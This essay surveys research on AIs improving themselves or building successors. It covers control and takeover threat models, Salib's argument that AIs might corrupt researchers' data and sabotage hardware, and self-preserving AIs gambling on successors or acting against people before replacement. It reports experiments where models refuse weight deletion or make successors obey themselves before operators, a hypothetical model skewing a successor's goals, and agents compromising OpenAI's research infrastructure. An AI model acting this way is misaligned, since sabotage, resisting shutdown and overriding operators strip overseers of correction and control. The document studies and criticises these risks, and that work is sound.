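An AI that can't read its own goals could try to train a separate successor to pursue whatever the AI would approve of, and to treat the AI's reactions as evidence of what that is. The AI would then be in the human's position in the off-switch game, and the successor would have the same reason to defer to it as the robot in the game has to defer to the human. Like the human, the AI would find it difficult to make sure that the training had worked. An AI that changes itself could do this only if it kept a copy of the old version to do the approving.

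### Stored copies of an earlier self

An AI can keep an exact copy of itself, which a computer can store unchanged for years and then start again. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that such copies would help institutions run by AIs pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Error-correcting codes would prevent the stored data from decaying, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

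People can preserve their own judgement only in much weaker ways. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, but nobody can ask them about a moral problem raised by a new technology. An institution could put that question to a stored mind. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy whenever a decision is unfamiliar or has high stakes, and telling it only what it needs to know. Because a one-sided account could mislead the copy, the institution would start several, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others.

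A majority vote can remove random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the off-switch game, a successor should stop deferring to one such copy when it is more than 90% confident, whereas it could gain from deferring to the majority of five until it is about 99% confident. But a vote can't correct shared blind spots, which copies of one mind tend to have.

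*AGI and Lock-in* also describes ways to detect drift. One is to check whether a later version's judgement depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, when that version agrees that the order shouldn't matter. Another is to look for an accurate summary of the later version's reasoning that would convince the earlier version that the later one had broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Other AIs could search for such summaries. If the disagreement persisted, the institution could choose a suboptimal option that was clearly not catastrophic.

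Drift is hard to distinguish from learning, since an earlier version may reject a conclusion only because it has not seen the reasons for it. To prevent drift, an institution could go as far as forbidding the enquiries that might cause it, but this would protect any mistakes in the original goals along with the goals themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that stop progress in philosophy or even technology.

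A stored copy also cannot enforce its own judgement. Somebody has to start it, and whoever does so decides what to tell it and whether to act on its answer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, the copy has authority because the institution's other AIs want to follow its decisions and supervise one another. The paper takes the institution's own power as given, by assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

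An AI that overwrites itself and leaves a backup on the same machine has nothing like this. Its successor controls the backup, and a successor with changed goals is the least likely to restore it. The AI would do better to give the backup, and some control over the machine, to another party before the change. At present, that party is usually human, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Such backups mainly let people correct AIs, and an AI benefits only if the people holding them want what it wants.

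### How people lose the ability to take work back

People could keep control of the backups and off switches and still be unable to use them. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Christiano gave two reasons it might be hard to take work back from AIs. The first is that people may have nobody else to give the work to. If AIs do it far more efficiently than anyone else, any person or company that stops using them falls behind, so people would have to stop together.

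The off-switch game can represent this dependence. Suppose that hospitals and power grids now rely on the system, so that switching it off is worth −15 instead of the 0 in the earlier example. Even a faultless human will let the bad action go ahead, because losing 10 is better than losing 15. The robot still obeys and the switch still works, but the human never has a good reason to press it, so deferring is now worth 2, the same as acting at once.

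Christiano's second reason is that people may not know whether things are going well, and by the time they find out, the AIs may be able to stop them from correcting the problem. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AIs of about human ability. If the AIs had the wrong goals, it would be as if every person had ten bad employees. The AIs might already control whatever people would need to give the work to someone else. He also expected that, unless people were very careful, AIs would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

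He did not think this had to begin with a fight. In his default picture of failure, people understand less and less of what is happening. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives subordinates orders, but nothing ever quite gets done and it is never clear who is to blame. No single decision marks this handover, as one would in a deliberate plan such as Redwood Research's proposal for deferring to AIs.

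Delegation can also change what people want. Christiano worried that AIs would alter how people talk to one another and think about their values. If this led society down a bad path, people would be content with the result, and there would be "no one looking outside of the system" to point out the mistake. They would be in much the same position as an AI that has changed its own goals. They might still control the off switch, but they would no longer hold the values that would have made them use it, and they would have no stored copies of their earlier selves to consult.

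### Anthropic's delays in 2026

One way to avoid losing control is to hand over more slowly. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security for the weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Pausing before pretraining leaves the most options open, because there is no new model yet to correct.

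Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This gives the company time to find a fault before the model can pass it on. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

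The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group's model suggests that the pretraining delay, during which other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group considers this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

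Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). They say the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Anthropic can also accept a wait because it has this nearly equal substitute, which Christiano thought people would lack if they tried to stop using AIs altogether. A wait that also barred use of the older model would slow progress much more, but it would also hurt the company much more.

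These forecasts estimate how long the measures would delay new capabilities, not how many faults the company would find during the delay. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious problem, but probably not one that appears only in long projects. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

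It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Independent evaluators could help settle such questions, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some who have roughly the same access as its employees.

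Competition limits how long one company can wait. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He proposes letting the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland expects disputes over how to judge the risk but supports this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

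## Would an AI refuse to build a smarter AI for the reasons humans fear one?

If an AI that builds a successor faces the same problem as its human makers, people's reasons for not building a smarter AI should apply to the AI too. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes this argument. Suppose alignment is hard and people build an agent about as intelligent as a person, probably with a goal they did not intend. The agent could pursue its goal better if it were more capable. But it knows that alignment is hard, so it can't be confident that a more capable version would have the same goal, and it stays as it is. A rapid, runaway gain in capability would then require an agent that was misaligned with people but could solve alignment for itself.

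The usual view, however, is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for this view on the grounds that being smarter helps with almost any goal. Omohundro expected AIs to want both to protect their goals and to improve their abilities. These two drives conflict when an improvement puts the AI's goals at risk, and the disagreement is about which drive would be stronger.

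### Gans's economic model

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the argument formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), before anyone had applied it to language models. The paper borrows a model of a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. People have strengths between 0 and 1. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts with no resources and a strength of 0, but it can spend resources on becoming stronger. If extra strength always brings in more resources than the AI spends to gain it, the AI keeps getting stronger until it can take everything from everyone.

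Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, since specialists learn faster. He also assumes that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power, and that this specialist's own goal is power.

Switching on such a specialist creates what Gans calls a control problem, which arises when the new AI has different interests from the agent that switched it on, is stronger than that agent, and wants more than that agent and everyone weaker hold in total. Suppose the paperclip AI has 50 tonnes of steel and the specialist could seize another 1,000 tonnes from people. The specialist would also take the original 50 tonnes and use all the steel to become more powerful. A rule that it must hand over any steel it did not need for this purpose would not help, because it would need all of it. The paperclip AI would then be unable to make any paperclips,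 so it leaves the specialist switched off and makes what it can with its own steel.

Gans's paperclip AI would still build research specialists, for example to find out how to turn wood into material for paperclips. A research AI lacks the strength to seize resources, so its maker can withhold them, and it has the same reason as its maker not to switch on a power specialist. The paperclip AI therefore gets better at making paperclips but has to trade for its materials. Gans concluded that under these conditions its existence could not make people worse off. According to *AI and the paperclip problem*, a summary of his column on the subject, people who give AIs the goal of acquiring power may be a greater threat.

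The result depends heavily on assuming that the specialist's goal must differ from its maker's. The paperclip AI might instead give it special skills and the same goal of making paperclips. Gans considers a related design, in which the specialist's goal is to supply the paperclip AI with resources. He argues that this specialist could never be certain its job was finished and could not turn itself back on once switched off, so it would keep gathering power in case its maker needed more. That problem applies to a specialist whose job is to supply another AI, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible, whoever made them, would use the steel as its maker would.

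Gans also concedes that his result reverses if a single AI can do its own learning and commit its later self to its original goal. The problem of stable self-improvement is whether an AI can make that commitment. His model assumes, without independent support, that it can't.

The argument also assumes that the paperclip AI can expect to make some paperclips if it refuses to build a smarter AI. This is true only if people let it keep what it has, since in a jungle economy anyone could take the steel of an AI with a strength of 0. If people were about to switch it off and scrap its factory, refusing would also leave it with nothing.

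### Salib's three capabilities

Salib presented his version in a forum post in 2023 and a longer paper in 2024. He wanted an argument that did not need Gans's assumptions, so his AI may retrain itself as well as build others, and may eventually learn to align them. He starts from the standard case for fearing a smarter AI, which is that any level of ability can go with any goal, that self-preservation and power are useful for most goals, and that alignment is hard. None of these claims is limited to AIs built by humans. He uses the example of AI1, which bends paperclips, and AI2, which casts them, to argue that alignment is hard for AI builders too. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

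Whether an AI would actually hold back depends, in his account, on when it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. They could emerge in six orders:

| | Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | improvement, risk, alignment | improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | moderate |
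| 2 | improvement, alignment, risk | improves to the limit at once | high |
| 3 | risk, improvement, alignment | pauses until it can do both | low |
| 4 | risk, alignment, improvement | pauses until it can do both | low |
| 5 | alignment, risk, improvement | improves to the limit at once | high |
| 6 | alignment, improvement, risk | improves to the limit at once | high |

In the first order, the AI starts improving itself before it recognizes the danger, then stops at whatever level it has reached when it does. In the second, it also starts before recognizing the danger, but by the time it does, it already knows how to avoid it, so it never stops. In the third, it recognizes the danger before it can improve itself, so it waits until it has solved alignment without the help of a smarter version. Salib expects that wait to be long.

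Salib thinks the third order is the most likely because it runs from the easiest problem to the hardest. An AI could solve them in another order, but this is unlikely, just as a mathematics student is unlikely to prove the Poincaré conjecture before deriving Pythagoras's theorem. An AI can see the risk only if it knows that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Salib argues that deliberate self-improvement requires this knowledge too, as well as the ability to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art.

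Alignment comes last because aligned AIs are apparently rare among capable ones, so a researcher trying to build one would probably find many ways of building unaligned ones first. Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can understand the danger after watching *Terminator 2*, only a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear another but was not very good at machine learning research.

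He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached the ability of an average human, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AIs would then both be working on alignment with about the same ability. If people solved it first, they could align the existing AIs, which would then improve themselves only in ways that kept human goals. He warned that people could waste this opportunity if they themselves made AIs superhuman.

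Salib also argues that several of the dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. In orders 4, 5 and 6, alignment comes before self-improvement, so solving alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should then be able to solve alignment soon. In orders 2, 5 and 6, alignment comes before any understanding of the risk, so alignment would have to happen more or less by itself. Only the first order would leave the danger moderate or high, and even there the AI would stop once it understood the risk.

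This reassurance treats two alignment problems as one. An AI has to give its successor the AI's own goals, while people have to give an AI human goals. If the AI's problem is easier, AIs could solve it well before people solve theirs. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* expects this difference, and points out that an AI's reluctance to change itself might be one of the main limits on its power. An AI that solved its own problem first would lose that reluctance while people still had no solution. One commenter on the post suggested that the AI's problem may be easier because the minds that two machine learning processes produce are probably more alike than either is like a human mind.

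The ranking of the first two capabilities is also uncertain. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects its rewrites by test scores, does not need to know that it has goals. Salib does not count improving AI without such knowledge as self-improvement, because the standard argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals, but he does call these systems a serious danger. If such systems produce most of the progress, nothing in the process could recognize the risk and stop.

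### Improvements that leave the goal alone

An AI can become much more capable without changing whatever determines its goals, and this objection narrows Salib's prediction the most. The AI could run on faster processors, learn more about the world, make more copies of itself, or train narrow AIs to use as tools. People take stimulants and practise better habits of reasoning without much worry that they will stop loving their families. An AI could also make the safest changes first and use its greater ability to check riskier ones. In *truepath's shortform*, a forum user called truepath asks why an AI would not face the alignment problem itself. A commenter who replied suspects that the problem is much easier for an agent expanding its own abilities than for one creating a new type of intelligence from scratch.

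Salib answers each of the main examples. A large gain in hardware would require many physical actions, possibly including building a chip factory, so people would have a chance to notice. Speed might affect goals. A copy of a human brain running thousands of times faster would find ordinary objects almost motionless and conversation with people very slow, and it might come to care about different things. Copies may become rivals if each copy's goals refer to itself. Even copies with the same goals could behave badly as a group, much as the actions of corporations and governments often diverge from their members' goals.

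These answers vary in strength. An AI would not need to build its own chip factory if companies were already buying it better chips. It could remove some of the danger from copies by forbidding them to copy themselves and deleting each one when its task was done. The point about speed is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason to increase speed gradually and check for changes, which an AI could do.

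When readers raised these points, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he said they were also less likely to transform an AI's abilities and were not what people worry about when humans improve AI. He argued that AI builders and human builders are still in the same position when a change does put goals at risk. This reply preserves the comparison but weakens the prediction, because if faster hardware, more copies and better knowledge can take an AI well past human level, an AI that refused to retrain itself would still progress by those means, only more slowly, instead of reaching a plateau.

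One commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* predicted this outcome and thought it would also change when an AI might turn against people. An AI that improved slowly would gain less from trying to take power early, and more from waiting until society depended on it.

Even retraining might not be very risky if each step were small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the first AIs able to do this work would face a problem much like ours and could use the method people had just used on them, which is to train the successor on difficult tasks that require following instructions and rely on it to generalise well. If that had worked for people, it might work for AIs. The similarity between the cases therefore suggests that an AI should be about as worried as a well-informed person in its place. That is a reason to expect refusal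 only if alignment is hard at each step.

### AIs that would go ahead anyway

As Salib's critics pointed out, an AI with a simple goal may be able to align its successor when others could not, so refusal might mainly restrain AIs with more humane goals. But a trained network may be unable to identify its own goal, even a simple one. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* suggests that an AI made by ordinary training could work out how to build a much more comprehensible kind of AI. The first AI would still have to find out what its own goal was before it could write that goal into the new design.

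Other AIs might not care whether their goals survive. Southan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. People differ in whether they want to preserve theirs. Some are horrified by wireheading (stimulating the brain's reward system directly), while others would welcome it. A reply to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom* ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement) adds that a superintelligent AI might pursue its goals as inconsistently as people do, or more so, and still be able to improve itself. An AI with several conflicting drives might also use the opportunity to remove some of them, which would look like a failure to preserve its goals but would be an improvement by the standards of its remaining drives.

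AIs willing to improve themselves matter even if they are rare. If nine AIs refuse to improve themselves and a tenth goes ahead, the tenth becomes the most capable, and the other nine can no longer keep things as they are by refusing. Salib recognises this problem, which resembles the race between AI companies, but thinks AIs could cooperate better than people. They might show each other their code, and exact copies of one AI could predict each other's choices. There might also be only a few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, and a single one would not need to coordinate with others.

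Showing code does not help much if nobody can read it. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that the other AI would have to understand the relevant parts, which may be a hard interpretability problem. But the AIs in his argument refuse to improve partly because they can't read the goals in a trained network. If they could read each other's networks well enough to trust a promise, they could probably read a successor's too, and would have less reason to refuse. Copies of the same AI could cooperate without this difficulty, but their cooperation would not extend to other AIs.

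The AIs would also have to stop people from building smarter systems. Salib suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results that lead nowhere. He says AIs could save people from themselves this way. But AIs deceiving their developers and sabotaging their work would itself be a serious loss of control, and the deception and sabotage would have to continue until alignment was solved.

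### How likely success has to be

"Alignment is hard" does not by itself tell a builder what to do. A difficult project can be worth attempting if the alternative is bad enough. Let Q be the value of not building the successor, S the value of building one that has the right goals, and F the value of building one that does not, all measured by the builder's own goals. If the probability of success is p, building has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. As long as S is greater than F, this exceeds Q when

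p > (Q − F) / (S − F).

With S = 100 and F = 0, the threshold in per cent is simply Q. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Builder's situation | Q, value of not building | Build if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| People whose lives are going fairly well | 60 | 60% |
| An AI that will probably soon be replaced by one with other goals | 10 | 10% |
| An AI that will almost certainly be replaced by one with other goals | 2 | 2% |

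Suppose alignment is as hard for the AIs as for the people, and each builder has a 30% chance of success. The people should not build, because 30 is less than 60, but both AIs should, because 30 is more than 10 or 2. Their decisions differ because the AIs have less to lose, even though they and the people agree about the risk.

Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he gives this as an extra reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is also a reason for an AI to gamble on building its own successor, since caution will not preserve its position for long. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI that wants to preserve itself, if it knew a new version would replace it, might act against people urgently without being certain that its plan would work. Developers could in principle stage a false replacement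 to see whether an AI reveals malicious goals, though the paper warns that they should do so only with extreme care and in isolation.

The decision also depends on F, the value of failure. For people, a misaligned successor could be far worse than an empty outcome that scores 0. If F is −100, people with Q at 60 need a chance of success above 80%. Failure may be milder for an AI. According to one reply to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine foom*, a successor might keep some of the AI's more important goals, and its extra power could make up for losing the others. If such a partial failure is worth 20, an AI with Q at 10 should build the successor whatever the odds, because even failure is better than staying as it is.

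A cautious builder can also wait and do more research. Suppose that waiting would raise an AI's chance of success from 30% to 90%, but that the AI might be replaced in the meantime. If it values success at 100 and failure or replacement at 0, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 90r, where r is the probability that it is still running when the research is done. It should wait only if r is greater than a third. Salib's long pause therefore makes sense for an AI that expects to keep running, but an AI that expects a new model to replace it in six months has reason to build now.

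People might be able to change this by offering the AI something better than replacement. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* considers a bargain in which people and an unaligned AI work on alignment together and each gets some of what they want. In the terms used here, the bargain would raise Q. But the post concludes that it is probably a terrible idea, because the AI could pretend to need help to win people's trust, both sides would have strong reasons to break the agreement, and the AI might solve its own alignment problem first and no longer need the people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise expects a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can take over.

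The rule applies only to an agent that has settled goals and compares its options by them, which many trained systems may not do. An AI with little to lose might also prefer another option, such as hiding a copy of itself or arguing with its developers. Replacement is a loss only if it sets back the AI's own goals. An AI that wanted what its developers wanted would not mind being replaced by a better model, and its value for Q would be close to theirs.

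### Progress up to late 2026

AI progress has not levelled off since Salib wrote. AI agents now do useful research on AI, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments and at Recursive. Salib expected AIs to refuse because average people can already understand the risk, and models could explain it in 2024. His reasoning would therefore apply even to models that don't meet his definition of human level, which requires an AI to match an average person at every cognitive task.

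The first two capabilities arrived in roughly the order he proposed, with models able to explain the danger before they were much use in AI research. Alignment remains unsolved, so on his account an AI with goals of its own should now prefer to stop.

The continued progress does not refute him, because his prediction applied only if AIs got to decide. People at AI companies decided to train each new generation and gave the models their research tasks. A slowdown would not have confirmed the prediction either, if people had chosen it, and Anthropic rather than its model decided on the delay in November 2026.

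The models' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Fan and colleagues' model edited a copy of its own weights when asked, and Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable model. Understanding the argument against self-improvement evidently does not make a model refuse to help with it. But developers train models to follow instructions and would probably retrain one that refused to do AI research, so a model's obedience is weak evidence of what an AI with settled goals would choose if it were free to decline.

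Such an AI might comply even if it accepted Salib's argument. If its developers will build the next model anyway, refusing leaves the successor's goals to somebody else, whereas helping might give the AI some influence over them. To test whether models would refuse for Salib's reasons, researchers would need to offer them a real choice about a successor, and training must not have already taught them which answer to give.

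## AI systems that build successors on human instructions

Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a stronger model because researchers asked it to, and most AI that takes part in building AI also does so at people's request. People set the goal, a model does much of the work, and people use the resulting system. Demski and Garrabrant's list does not include this arrangement, since in each of their cases the successor should serve the agent that builds it. When a model builds a successor for human principals, the successor can be exactly what the model wanted and still be wrong for the people who asked for it.

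### Three parties with three goals

Suppose a company wants an assistant that explains medical test results. Some patients would rather not hear every discouraging detail, so the company wants the assistant to leave such details out of 10% of conversations. It asks its current model to train the assistant. Earlier training has made this model slightly too inclined to spare people's feelings, and by its own standards the right rate is 20%. The first successor it trains leaves such details out of 30% of conversations.

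The company's target for the successor's rate is 10%, and the model's is 20%. At 30%, both targets require lowering the rate. The model retrains the successor until the rate falls to 20% and then stops, ten points above the company's target. If the retraining had overshot to 15%, meeting the model's target would have required raising the rate, while meeting the company's would have required lowering it further.

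| Successor leaves details out of | The company wants to | The model, by its own goal, wants to |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of conversations | lower it to 10% | lower it to 20% |
| 20% | lower it to 10% | keep it |
| 15% | lower it to 10% | raise it to 20% |
| 10% | keep it | raise it to 20% |
| 5% | raise it to 10% | raise it to 20% |

If the successor protects its goal, it will try to keep its own rate, whatever that is, and will aim for the same rate in any assistant it builds later. Only the company has a reason to close that gap, and it also wants to correct the model itself because the model will go on to train other systems.

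The company could easily mistake the model for a faithful one, because the model found a fault that nobody had pointed out and removed half of the excess, as a faithful model might have done on its way to 10%. If the company also lets the model grade the result, a successor at 20% will pass and one at 10% will fail.

The model may aim for 20% because it prefers that rate, or because it is trying to give the company what it wants and has guessed wrong. Christiano drew this distinction in a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. He expected an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences to pass the distortion on to the agents it builds. A corrigible agent would want to build agents that share the overseer's real preferences, even if its own differ from them. When the company explains that it wants 10%, a model that had guessed wrong will retrain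 the successor, but a model that prefers 20% will do so only if it accepts being overruled or expects the company to check.

### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change, and human review has become a bottleneck.

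Claude is strongest when people give it a goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models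 of the size Anthropic deploys.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

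In December 2025, OpenAI warned that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

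People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

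A model that builds its successor works inside the systems used for training and testing, so it can damage them. OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service on July 20 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

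Restricting one model did not slow other work. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might be good at cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Anthropic's older models similarly stay in use during its 14-day wait.

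### Experiments on what a model takes itself to be

A model instructed to build its successor might also depart from its instructions because it regards the successor as a continuation of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) tested whether this depends on what the model understands by "I".

Hao and Ho trained five open models to give five different answers about what they were. One version identified with its weights, one with the running process, one with its whole family of past and future models, one with its goal and one with its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs about what it was, what counted as the same individual, which changes it would survive and when it would end. The weights version, for example, learned that it would end when no copy of its weights existed. Hao and Ho removed any answer that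 expressed a wish, intention or value judgement, so the training data contained no instructions for a model to protect itself.

The training still changed what the models chose. When a maintainer proposed to replace their weights and delete every copy, models that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than before training. Yet they agreed to be shut down and have their weights deleted in 74% of responses when an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models agreed in 47% and 58% of responses, respectively.

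In one of Hao and Ho's scenarios, the model has developed a more capable successor at the operator's request and will soon retire, leaving a backup. The successor has no goal, preferences or clear idea of what it is yet. The model can train it to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that obeys the model and its backup before the operator, or as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator.

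In another scenario, the model prepares training data for a successor. The data contain six groups of examples, each with a different account of what an AI is, in equal shares. (The sixth identifies an AI with its weights together with its tools.) The model can keep the shares equal or give one group half of the total. The averages across the five models were:

| The model identifies with | Successor follows operator | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first | Model gives its own self-conception half the data |
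|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 96% | 4% | 0% | – |
| Its weights | 85% | 11% | 4% | 77% |
| Its running process | 86% | 10% | 4% | 69% |
| Its model family | 43% | 48% | 8% | 88% |
| Its goal | 46% | 44% | 10% | 77% |
| Its preferences | 41% | 43% | 17% | 67% |

A newly trained successor can share a model's family, goal or preferences, but not its running process or weights. The models made the successor their continuation much more often when they identified with something it could share.

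Hao and Ho describe this choice as going against the operator's instruction. But they gave the model no instruction about it and told it, "You are deciding how the successor is configured." The "continuation" option also didn't specify whom the successor would obey. A smaller effect than the headline result, but a more worrying one, involved the option that clearly took authority away from the operator, in which the successor obeyed the model first. No untrained model chose this option, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose it in 8% to 17% of responses.

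The choice of training data may also have a simpler explanation. A model that has just learned one account of what an AI is may treat that account as correct and choose data that teaches it to the successor. Models that identified with their running process usually passed that view on, even though no successor could be the same process.

Hao and Ho used a third scenario, with no backup, to distinguish a wish to spread a belief from a wish to continue. For example, a model that identified with its preferences could give its successor those preferences or different ones, and could choose whether to have the successor trained to identify with whatever preferences it received. A model that wanted only to spread its belief could have chosen different preferences and the identity training. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the equivalent choice in only 2% or 3%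 of responses. In 94% to 98%, they gave the successor what they identified with.

Hao and Ho conclude that these models wanted to continue themselves, but two of their other results weaken this conclusion. First, the untrained models also kept their preferences in 98% of responses, so the new self-conceptions did not create the tendency. Second, three of the models mostly kept an unrelated system's features when they configured its successor. The share of features that gpt-oss and Gemma kept was within about seven percentage points of the share they kept for their own successors, while Muse's was 13 to 28 points lower. Much of the apparent wish to continue may therefore be a habit of leaving approved settings alone.

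The experiments measured which options models chose from a list in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and could not alter a real successor. Hao and Ho used LoRA instead of training all the weights, used a single random seed, and did not test whether the effects would survive further training. The models also differed in ways that the averages do not show. Before training, Gemma approved copying itself in 69% of responses, and each of the five self-conceptions reduced this to 12% or less. In the other four models, approval started at 3% or less and rose, in most cases by a large amount.

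### Where self-improvement ends

If a model's choices depend on what it takes itself to be, the same act can be self-improvement for one model and successor-building for another:

| What the model does | Identifies with its weights | Identifies with its family | Identifies with its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits some of its weights and keeps its goal | makes a successor | changes itself | changes itself |
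| Trains a new model in its family with a different goal | makes a successor | changes itself | makes a successor |
| Trains another company's model to share its goal | makes a successor | makes a successor | changes itself |

A model that identified with its weights would, by its own standards, cease to exist if it replaced them with an improved version, even though most people would call this self-improvement. If it identified with its goal instead, it could regard a separately built system as itself.

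What a model counts as itself affects what it might want, but not what it can find out. An edited copy is still easier to compare with the original than a newly trained network is, and humans can still retrain or shut down the successor to the same extent. There are therefore two boundaries between self-improvement and successor-building, one that depends on how the builder makes the new system and one that depends on what the builder cares about preserving.

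In arguing that the boundary of the self is unimportant, Demski and Garrabrant assume an agent that cares only about its goals. A model that also wants its own weights or its model family to survive could prefer a successor that counts as itself, even if one that does not would serve its other goals better.

Developers can't avoid the issue just by telling a model that it is only its running process. In Hao and Ho's experiments, models given this identity usually handed successors over to the operator. But they refused a restart 52 percentage points more often than the original models, and they accepted an identical replacement in only 11% of responses. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's published rules for its models and Anthropic's constitution both leave open what a model's "I" refers to, and argue that training will produce some answer anyway.

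### When agents trained their own leader

A small version of this task took place in 2026 in the AI Village, an ongoing public experiment in which AI agents work together. The organisers asked GPT-5.5, two Claude Opus models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a leader for themselves.

The agents paid more attention to speed and cost than to who would lead them. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model and 35 training examples, although fine-tuning usually needs hundreds or thousands. They eventually got a small model running, but it could do little more than post a message. The organisers then told them to use the most capable model they could fine-tune, and they chose another copy of Kimi K2.6. They trained it on 22 examples made by asking the existing Kimi to act as the leader they wanted.

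The agents wanted a leader who was concise, calm and good at building consensus. Their leader often gave orders in capital letters and kept them working on a dashboard of statistics about the Village for 20 hours over five days. They praised it throughout and never voted it out, though they could have. The agents had therefore mostly specified a management style. When the organisers asked separate copies of some of the same models the question, the copies described good leadership more thoughtfully.

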